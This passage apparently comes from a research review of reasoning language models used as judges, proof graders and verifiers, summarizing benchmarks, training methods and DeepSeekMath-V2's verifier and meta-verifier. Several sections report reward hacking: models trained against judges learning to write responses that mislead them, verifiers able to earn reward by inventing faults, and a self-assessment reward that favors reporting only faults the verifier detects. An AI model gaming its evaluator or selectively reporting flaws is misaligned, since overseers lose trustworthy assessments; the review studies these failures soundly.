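*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made 22,000 pairs of responses without human labels. In the math pairs, the worse response has a wrong final answer, and in the chat pairs, it answers a slightly altered version of the user's request. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4's scores as labels and gave extra reward for matching them closely. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models, then trained it on existing preference data with the same +1 or −1 reward as Heimdall.

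| Judge | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 (70 billion parameters) | JudgeBench | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| JudgeLRM (7 billion) | PandaLM | 59.8 | 75.1 |
| RM-R1 (32 billion) | RewardBench | 85.8 | 91.4 |

The rows use different measures. J1's JudgeBench score counts a verdict as correct only if the model picks the right response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The PandaLM score is an F1 score against human labels, and the RewardBench score is plain accuracy.

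J1's gains were largest where one response is objectively right. On pairs of solutions to MATH problems, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.0%, but on a large set of human preferences between chatbot responses, it rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Most of the training pairs came from chat, but the bad response in those pairs answered an altered request, so its flaws may have been more obvious than those in the responses people usually choose between. J1 also improved on RewardBench, from 85.4% to 93.3%, although Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to select the model.

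JudgeLRM transferred less well. On PandaLM, it had a higher F1 score than both an ordinary supervised version (68.0) and DeepSeek-R1 (72.5), although R1 agreed with the human labels slightly more often. But in the RM-R1 paper's later tests on three other benchmarks, JudgeLRM averaged 64.3, compared with 73.9 for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. Adding a small reward for reasoning longer than 120 tokens left JudgeLRM's agreement with people unchanged and lowered its F1 score to 71.3.

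RM-R1 is prompted to solve mathematics and coding problems itself before it compares the responses, and to write a list of criteria first for other requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, but in their tests it raised the RewardBench score from 85.8 to 89.5, about two thirds of the full method's gain. They also used the same data to train a version that gives verdicts without reasoning. It nearly matched RM-R1 on RewardBench (90.9 against 91.4) but was well behind on RMB, another set of comparisons (65.9 against 73.0), so learning to reason seems to have helped mainly with transfer.

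Rewarding a model for its verdict does not guarantee that its reasons are good. In one example, two chatbots list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and RM-R1 correctly picks the second list. Its reasoning gives accuracy the most weight and faults the first list for including vision loss, on the grounds that this is not typical. Sickle-cell disease can damage the eyes, so the objection is questionable, though Chen and colleagues present the example as good judging. The training would have rewarded this verdict whether or not the objection was sound.

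In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, ThinkPRM, using human labels for each step of a solution. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, kept 1,000 checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label, and fine-tuned reasoning models on them without reinforcement learning. Selecting checks only by their verdict on the final answer produced a much worse judge, even with almost twice as much data. Although ThinkPRM's training examples were all mathematics, it also picked better solutions in physics and programming than a classifier trained on about 100 times as many labels, leading by 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming.

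Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether trained judges can handle new kinds of tasks. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge trained to answer yes/no questions about single images could also choose between two images, while a version trained with supervised learning struggled with the new format. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning judges for agents as still under-explored.

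A harder test of a judge is to use its judgments as the reward for training another model, because that training favors any response the judge overrates. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges without reasoning learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses heavily. Models trained against reasoning judges did well even when a stronger, separate judge graded them, but partly because they learned to write responses that mislead judges. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored about as high as o3 on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark this way. High accuracy on a fixed set of responses therefore doesn't show that a judge will stay accurate when a model is trained to score well with it.

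### A judge that stopped reasoning

Apart from J1's chat pairs, most of the labels for these judges came from an answer key, people or a stronger model. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to solve and judge without any of these. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer is treated as correct. As a judge, the model is rewarded for accepting solutions with that answer and for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer. It also drops a problem from the training data if its checks mostly reject the most common answer, because otherwise it would keep rewarding itself for mistakes that it makes consistently.

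Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own solutions to MATH problems from 54.0% to 86.5%. Much of that rise came from better solving. The share of its solutions that were correct rose from 50.1% to 76.8%, so accepting every solution would have scored about 4 points below the model's judgments before training and about 10 points below them afterward. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved only 14.6% of the problems, so rejecting every solution would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the model's judgments.

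The clearest evidence of better judging comes from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. During training, the share of wrong solutions it identified rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed at about 5%. Some of this skill carried over to judging other models' work. On mathematical pairs from RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 58.6% to 70.0%.

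Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B without letting it reason at length before its verdicts. Within 100 training steps, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to only stock verdicts such as "The answer is correct". It also judged much less accurately than the version that could reason at length. The responses probably shrank because a bare verdict still earned the reward about half of the time and the short analyses rarely changed the outcome, so training did little to reinforce them.

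Another version failed differently, by rejecting nearly everything. It was trained with a different learning algorithm and on unequal numbers of solutions to accept and reject. As with Heimdall's filter, the judge learned to examine the solutions only when the training data gave it no easier way to earn the reward.

### Was the ability missing, or only untrained?

General reasoning models seem to have had much of the ability to judge solutions before they were trained for it. Heimdall outperformed o1-mini after fewer than 20 training steps, and ThinkPRM's largest model took about four hours to train on one GPU. So little training is unlikely to have taught the models much new mathematics. More likely, they learned to apply what they knew to someone else's solution.

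ThinkPRM also found that, before fine-tuning, reasoning models often solved the problem instead of judging the solution, repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or gave a verdict in the wrong format. After fine-tuning, the smallest model scored over 70 points higher on the harder parts of ProcessBench, and much of that gain must have come from finishing with a readable verdict. Low scores on tests like this can therefore understate how well reasoning models recognize errors before fine-tuning.

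The J1 study allows a more direct comparison between training on reasoning in general and training to judge. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same Llama model on 800,000 examples from R1, most of them solutions to problems. J1's training used 22,000 comparisons:

| Llama 3.3 70B | JudgeBench | Correctness pairs (PPE) | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.6 | 65.7 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuned on R1's examples | 46.0 | 71.1 | 80.8 |
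| Trained to judge (J1) | 60.0 | 72.9 | 82.7 |

On two of the three benchmarks, R1's examples brought most of the improvement that J1 got from learning to judge, but on JudgeBench they brought none. Reasoning training can therefore make a model a better judge without practice at judging, but not reliably.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that as models got better at solving problems during training, their ability to judge their own answers did not improve to match, even on the same task. But models trained only to judge their own answers became about as good at solving as models trained to solve, and reasoned more efficiently. Training on both tasks improved both skills. This supports the view that judging was undertrained, but it also makes gains like Heimdall's harder to interpret, because a model trained as a judge may score higher partly by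 becoming a better solver.

Training a weaker model to judge also doesn't make it as good a judge as a stronger model. J1 scored 60.0 on JudgeBench after this training, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9 with only a prompt.

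## How well do reasoning models grade proofs written in ordinary language?

In one large study, the best reasoning models judged whether a competition proof was valid about as reliably as expert graders. They are worse at giving the exact mark an expert would, and they accept many flawed proofs at university level. On the few tests that cover both writing and grading proofs, the models that write the best proofs are not clearly the best graders.

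### What makes proofs hard to judge

A grader often can't check a proof by solving the problem again and comparing answers, because many problems give the conclusion and ask only for an argument. Even when there is a final answer, getting it right is weak evidence that the proof is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected over 5,000 model-written proofs and had experts mark each one correct or incorrect. On a set of competition problems with final answers, requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

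A single gap can also invalidate a whole proof, as when an argument covers only four of five cases. Models seldom point out the gaps in their own proofs. More than 1,700 incorrect proofs contained only 114 admissions that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five came from o3.

Graders also differ on how much detail a proof needs. One will accept "by a standard argument" where another wants the argument written out. When two experts graded the same proof for Dekoninck and colleagues, they gave the same verdict 90.4% of the time. Most of their disagreements, however, arose because one had overlooked an error. A program can settle such questions for proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but most mathematicians write in ordinary language.

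Some tests of grading ask for a pass/fail verdict, and others for a mark from 0 to 7, the scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Tests also differ in what they show the judge. Some provide only the problem and the proof, while others add a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root:

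| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show that two related polynomials are missing the same power of *x* | 2 |
| Deduce that a third polynomial is missing two powers in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

A proof that stops after the second step gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed last step gets at most 5. A judge with this grading scheme can look for each step in the proof. Without the scheme, the judge also has to work out which steps a proof needs and how many points each is worth.

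### Pass/fail verdicts

Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 of their proofs, of which 36% were correct. Rejecting every proof would therefore have scored 64%.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Second human grader | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% |
| o3 | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% |

o3 beat GPT-4.1, an ordinary model of the same age, by 22 points. GPT-4.1 did worse than a judge that rejects everything. The advantage of reasoning models at finding errors in short solutions therefore extends to full proofs.

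The human figure comes from a larger set of proofs than the 292, but the comparison is otherwise reasonable because both figures measure agreement with a single grader who may be wrong. If graders make independent mistakes, 90.4% agreement means each is wrong about 5% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-5 would be right about 94% of the time, compared with 95% for a human grader.

The study also suggests that the judges' grading errors did not come mainly from being unable to solve the problems. With a correct reference solution, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A judge that could grade only by solving the problem itself and comparing the proof with its own solution should have gained more, although a reference solution is less useful when the proof uses a different approach.

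o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini graded their own proofs less accurately than those by other models. For example, o3 graded 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85–88% of those by three other models. Only the open model Qwen3-235B was not less accurate on its own proofs. Each figure is based on a small number of proofs, but the results fit the finding by Lu and colleagues that models accept more errors in solutions resembling their own.

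Reinforcement learning on a corpus of human-graded proofs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's grading accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, though the training and test proofs came from the same collection.

### Newer models and the effect of the prompt

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on three sets of olympiad proofs, without giving them reference solutions or marking schemes. On the two sets with marks, they counted a proof as correct only if the experts had given it all 7 points. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the leading models but accepted flawed proofs about 13 percentage points more often.

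The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt that required strict, step-by-step grading lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27 points. It made models reject correct proofs, possibly because a step can look unjustified on its own but make sense within the whole argument. The averages include this prompt, so they probably understate how well GPT-5.2 can grade.

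The team also gave each judge the same proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts matched. Higher effort made verdicts more repeatable in every model tested. Repeatability is useful, but a judge can make the same mistake three times. A model at low effort had the highest average accuracy in the main comparison.

### Copying a flaw and repairing it

Naik and colleagues read cases in which judges had accepted flawed proofs and found two common failures. In one, the judge repeats the flawed step and approves it. Their example involves an invalid way of combining inequalities. A simple error of this kind is to conclude from *a* > *b* and *c* > *d* that *a* − *c* > *b* − *d*, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. A judge can easily miss the error if it restates the step in its own words without trying numbers or deriving it. Qwen3-8B similarly repeated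 and approved faulty arithmetic on ProcessBench.

In the other failure, the judge fills a gap in the proof without saying so. One proof in the study leaves out part of a case analysis, and GPT-OSS-120B supplies the missing justification itself and accepts the proof. The judge may understand the mathematics perfectly well, but it grades the proof it has completed instead of the one it was given. This failure could become more common as models get better at solving problems, because a stronger solver can fill more gaps.

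The team then had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. It found 12 prompts, and for 137 of the proofs, at least one of them led the model to the right error. Another model had labeled the errors with the help of correct solutions, and the researchers checked 15 of its labels. One prompt uses the repair habit by asking the model to fix the proof, then reject the original if it needed any real fixing.

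The model could therefore recognize nearly all of these errors, but not with any single prompt. The strictest prompt found 108 of the 140. Individual prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so a judge that rejected a proof whenever any prompt did would reject far too many correct ones.

For actual grading, the agent searched for a better-balanced combination and found one that uses 12 calls to the model. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialized ones, such as checking whether each theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks. The judge accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls accept it. On the ProofBench dataset, which the agent had not used in its search, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that got the same verdict in all three runs rose from 77%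 to 92%.

Both the variety of prompts and the separate calls seem to matter. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did only about as well as an ordinary prompt, and repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the mixture of prompts. Repeated calls tend to share their mistakes, as Jayarao and colleagues also found for short verdicts.

### Cheap judges with a reference solution

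Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found no clear advantage for expensive models when judges could see a reference solution. The test used 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-marked proofs from Google DeepMind, and counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human grader on 87.5% of the proofs in the best of its four runs and 85.1% on average, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a sixth of a cent per proof, and Opus cost 16 cents.

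Grayzel then ran three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark. The error rates and balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Raw agreement | False acceptances | False rejections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 10% | 19% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 18% | 11% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 28% | 5% | 84% |
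| Pass if two of the three agree | 86.3% | 16% | 9% | 87% |
| Pass only if all three agree | 87.9% | 7% | 22% | 85% |

The judges differ greatly in strictness but have nearly the same balanced accuracy. Passing a proof only when all three judges pass it gives the highest raw agreement with the human graders, mainly because about two thirds of the proofs should fail, which favors a strict judge. Someone who needs to keep flawed proofs out might still prefer this rule, but the human graders failed about one in seven of the proofs it passes.

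Grayzel suggests that the reference solution closed the gap Naik and colleagues found between small and leading models, which it may have helped to do, but thinking effort is another likely reason. Grayzel used the highest setting available, while Naik and colleagues did not use high effort for the small models in their main comparison. In an exploratory test, raising GPT-OSS-120B from minimal to maximum effort increased its agreement with human verdicts from 72% to 84%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about four times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at its default setting, but its agreement stayed at 84.0%. Extra thinking therefore helps some proof judges a lot, while others don't improve, at least above a certain budget.

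### Measuring agreement on marks

Agreement on marks out of 7 can be measured in many ways, and the same judge can look very different depending on the measure. For example, an expert might give four proofs 7, 7, 1 and 0, while a judge gives them 6, 7, 1 and 3.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail agreement, pass at 6 | Share of proofs with the same verdict | 100% |
| Pass/fail agreement, pass at 7 | The same, with a stricter threshold | 75% |
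| Exact match | Share of proofs with the same mark | 50% |
| Within one point | Share of marks at most one point apart | 75% |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between the marks | 1.0 point |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with large errors weighted heavily | 0.85 |

The last measure compares the squared differences between the two sets of marks with those expected by chance:

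kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

The squared differences here are 1, 0, 0 and 9, which average 2.5. Squaring makes a three-point difference count nine times as much as a one-point difference. Pairing every expert mark with every mark from the judge gives an average squared difference of 16.6, so kappa is 1 − 2.5 / 16.6, or 0.85. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

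Cohen's kappa serves a similar purpose for pass/fail verdicts. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With the threshold at 7, the expert passes half of the proofs and the judge passes a quarter, so they would agree half of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 75% gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

A model's marks can correlate closely with human marks even if it gives every proof two points too many, because correlation measures only whether the two sets of scores rise together. Correlation between average marks can also be high when the model often misgrades individual proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro marked proofs by 14 models, using reference solutions and grading guidelines. Its average marks for the models had a correlation of 0.96 with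 the human averages on an easier set of 30 problems, and 0.93 on a harder set. But on IMO-GradingBench, from the same team, the best judge put only 54% of proofs in the right category (correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect).

Averaging explains much of the contrast. If a judge is typically off by 2 points on each proof and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 2 / √30, or about 0.4 points. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models but still be a poor choice for marking any one proof. IMO-GradingBench scores each proof separately, so errors can't cancel out, and its judges see no reference solution or guidelines.

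### How much a marking scheme helps

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of these materials directly. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with expert marks from 0 to 7. The table shows the mean absolute error in points.

| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
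| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Most of the benefit came from the marking scheme. Without any materials, R1 was hardly better than GPT-4o, so reasoning training alone had not made it a usable grader. Both models overrated proofs by about 2.6 points on average. They may well have done worse than a judge that gave every proof 0, whose mean error would equal the average expert mark. That average ranged from 1.26 on the hardest competition to 3.09 on the easiest.

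The team's best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both kinds of material and takes the median of five marks, with a mean error of 0.926 points. Part of this accuracy came from using the same marking schemes as the experts. When the team gave o3 newly generated schemes, its marks were further from the experts' marks. In a review of 50 proofs with large errors, ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the scheme but made a false central claim. It also penalized some proofs twice for the same flaw.

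A grader that errs by about a point can still choose well among proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and experts marked all of them. The proofs that ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a simple pass/fail judge and 4.62 for the best proof of each problem. Marks out of 7 work better here because a pass/fail judge can't rank the proofs it accepts, or choose the least bad when it rejects them all.

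Dekoninck and colleagues avoided this problem without marking schemes by having o4-mini compare its own proofs in pairs. Choosing among eight proofs by judging or marking each one separately raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to about 36%, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. In tests by Ma and colleagues, ProofGrader beat tournaments too.

### A harder test of marks

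*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts at grading proofs that contain planted errors. The researchers added flaws to correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, with each flaw meant to lose a set number of points. This produced 48 solutions. Two experts graded them, and their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.76.

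With a reference solution and marking scheme, every model had a kappa below 0.70, a level that some research on automated scoring treats as acceptable. With only the problem and the solution to be graded, none exceeded 0.53. The added materials raised kappa by 0.06 on average and helped less than they had on ProofBench. Some smaller models did worse with them because they failed to follow the reference solution.

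The experts' marks differed by 1.1 points (the root mean square, which weights large differences more), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was off by 2.1 points even when it took the most common of 16 marks. Gemini 3 Pro was 1.4 points too generous on average. Its kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 with a method that makes the model argue for each possible mark and then rate how fair each argument is. The method runs more checks on the marks that look most promising.

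The test has only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little. The planted errors may also not be representative of naturally occurring ones, a concern that also applies to PRMBench. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to claim models can mark olympiad proofs as experts do.

### University proofs and students' work

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested judges on more than 1,300 model-written proofs for 272 problems drawn from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses rather than competitions. Human experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, and 67.7% of the proofs passed with a score of at least 0.9.

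GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Its overall pass rate of 74.1% implies that it also failed about 9% of the acceptable proofs, which gives it a balanced accuracy of about 77%. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the acceptable ones. Its overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' only because these errors partly offset each other.

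The judges' leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object or cover every case, several judges gave much higher marks than the experts did. In complex analysis, some judges graded more harshly than the experts, who tend to accept routine steps without a full derivation.

Changing the marking instructions made little difference to how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under one that penalized advanced theorems used without proof. This is consistent with the large effect of marking schemes on ProofBench, because here the judge had a rubric in both conditions. The result suggests that a judge may not apply a stricter standard just because it is told to.

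Students' work seems even harder to grade. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models grade 224 handwritten high-school exam answers, which the team had converted to text. The answers were worked solutions to 14 problems, not formal proofs, and the models had a reference answer with points for each step.

| Judge | Exact match, students' answers | Exact match, model-written answers |
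|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% |

A second human grader gave the same mark as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 students' answers and never differed by two points or more, so the rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently. Each model was off by at least two points on more than a quarter of the answers.

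Gemini 3 Pro's large grading errors most often came from misjudging how serious a student's mistake was. It often gave credit for later steps after a calculation mistake, while the human graders followed the rubric strictly. Three alternative prompts made little difference, and the two best models stayed below 40% even when shown two marked answers to the same problem. Rewriting students' answers in a standard style fixed only about one in nine of the large grading errors, so untidy writing isn't the main cause. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes than models do. This is consistent with their measurements of the text, but they did not show that it causes the grading errors.

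### Why the studies seem to conflict

GPT-5 came within about a point of human agreement on the Open Proof Corpus, while its successor GPT-5.2 matched only a third of the marks on students' exams. Much of this difference comes from how the studies measure agreement. A judge that gives a 3 instead of a 1 still fails the proof, so the error doesn't affect a pass/fail score, but it lowers exact match and kappa.

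The measure can't explain the difference between GPT-5.2's pass/fail results. At high effort, GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of flawed proofs on IMO-GradingBench in the study by Naik and colleagues, while GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% on QEDBench. One likely reason is that the flawed proofs on QEDBench contain subtler errors, since experts passed two thirds of all proofs there but only about a third on IMO-GradingBench. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges of short solutions also missed more errors when the writer was stronger. The prompts also differed, and an instruction to excuse obvious steps makes it easier for a judge to excuse a real gap.

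Many of the disputed proofs are nearly complete. When all three of Grayzel's low-cost judges passed a proof that the human grader had failed, the human mark was 4 or 5 in 32 of 45 cases. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to assign such a proof either a passing mark or at most 1. GPT-5.5 then regraded 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, and agreed with the human 22 times and the judges 18 times. Human graders also disagree with each other. For 11 graduate problems in graph theory, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, report kappas between pairs of human graders from 0.48 to 0.83. Some apparent judge errors are therefore disagreements about standards, but such disagreements can't explain why some judges pass more than a third of flawed proofs.

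### Grading compared with writing proofs

Luong and colleagues tested five models on writing and grading proofs for the same 30 hard problems. The table shows the share of points each model earned for its own proofs, and how often it placed other proofs from IMO-GradingBench in the right one of four categories. The categories are about equally common, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

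| Model | Writing, share of points | Grading, accuracy | Grading, corrected for chance | Grading, mean error (share of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 11.4% | 47.3% | 30% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 26% | 30.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 39% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 37% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 34% | 18.4% |

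The last model, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, earned more than three times as many points as o3 for its own proofs but chose the right category slightly less often when grading. Its mean grading error was a little smaller, so it was probably about as good a grader as o3, or slightly better. The proof and grading scales aren't equivalent. Choosing between "almost correct" and "partly correct" depends partly on convention, which may limit how much greater mathematical ability can improve grading. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that judging improves automatically as solving does.

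Results from the Open Proof Corpus suggest a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the most correct proofs and o4-mini came close, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B were well behind. As judges, all four scored 81–85%. Dekoninck and colleagues did not report the two kinds of error separately, so the judging scores can't be put on the same scale as the proof-writing scores.

On QEDBench, GPT-5 Pro wrote acceptable proofs for 76.8% of the problems. As a judge, the newer GPT-5.2 Pro had a balanced accuracy of about 77%, which is only 53% after correction for chance. The comparison involves two versions of a model, and the judge also graded other models' proofs, but it suggests that by early 2026 models were better at writing university proofs than at judging them. The newest judges in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were already available in May 2026, so the results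 may understate how well the strongest models grade at the end of the year.

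## Can a trained proof checker improve the model that writes the proofs?

A trained proof checker can probably improve the model that writes the proofs, at least in competition mathematics. The best-documented example is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from November 2025 that DeepSeek trained to check proofs, write proofs and assess its own. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. However, its expert-graded results also relied on a very large search, so they don't show how much training with the checker helped. A model trained this way may learn to make errors that the checker misses.

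### Why DeepSeek trained a checker

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards for final answers can't reliably teach a model to write proofs, because a proof may have no final answer or may reach the right one by bad reasoning. Models trained on such rewards also often judged proofs valid despite obvious logical flaws. Shao and colleagues describe this as the lack of a generation–verification gap, though they don't measure the gap. If a model can't recognize a good proof more reliably than it can write one, its judgements are of little use for improving its proofs.

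They therefore trained the judge first. They reasoned that people can find faults in a proof without a reference solution, and that a proof is more likely to be valid if many attempts to find a fault have failed.

### Training the checker

The team collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with small errors or omissions, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error or gap.

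The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives its own score. If the experts' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier earns

reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A verifier that gives 1 to a proof worth 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that gives 1 to a worthless proof earns nothing.

Because this reward depends only on the score, a verifier can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a 0, even if the fault it cites doesn't exist. RM-R1's training had the same weakness.

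To close the loophole, experts also rated the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings, which measure whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a fault could reduce the reward to zero. On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But those ratings came from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had been trained to score well on, so ratings by experts would have been better evidence.

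General models also often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 university-level proofs and compared the models' reasons with experts' notes. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but its reasons matched the experts' well enough in only 55% of the flawed proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. When Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier, they also rewarded it for its reasons, and their meta-verifier could see the experts' notes, which makes invented faults easier to spot.

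Checking a verifier's criticisms mainly keeps it from rejecting correct proofs. It does much less to keep the verifier from accepting flawed ones, because a verifier that misses a flaw may produce no criticism to check.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The next step was to train a generator, using the verifier's score as the reward for each proof. The generator also had to assess its own proof in the verifier's format. Its reward was

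reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is 1 minus the distance between the generator's score and the verifier's, with the result multiplied by a rating of the written analysis. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table shows the most each response can earn, assuming a perfect rating for the analysis.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 0 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 1 |
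|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

For a proof worth 0.5, a model that scores it honestly and gives a sound analysis earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the model claims a score of 1, it earns at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50, and probably less, because an analysis that defends a flawed proof should get a poor rating. Writing a better proof still matters most, since even the lowest reward for a correct proof, 0.76, is higher than the maximum of 0.62 for a partly correct one.

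"Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier. Suppose the verifier gives a score of 1 to a proof with a small gap that the generator has detected. Reporting the gap yields a reward of at most 0.88, while rating the proof as perfect can yield 1. The reward therefore encourages the generator to report only the faults that the verifier can find.

### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. DeepSeek labelled these automatically by checking each proof many times and then checking the criticisms.

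Suppose 16 analyses of a proof include three that score it 0, two that score it 0.5 and eleven that score it 1. The meta-verifier reviews each of the five analyses with scores below 1 several times, and an analysis counts as valid if most of its reviews confirm its criticisms. If enough of the three analyses that scored the proof 0 are valid, the proof is labelled 0. If none of the five is valid, it is labelled 1. In unclear cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

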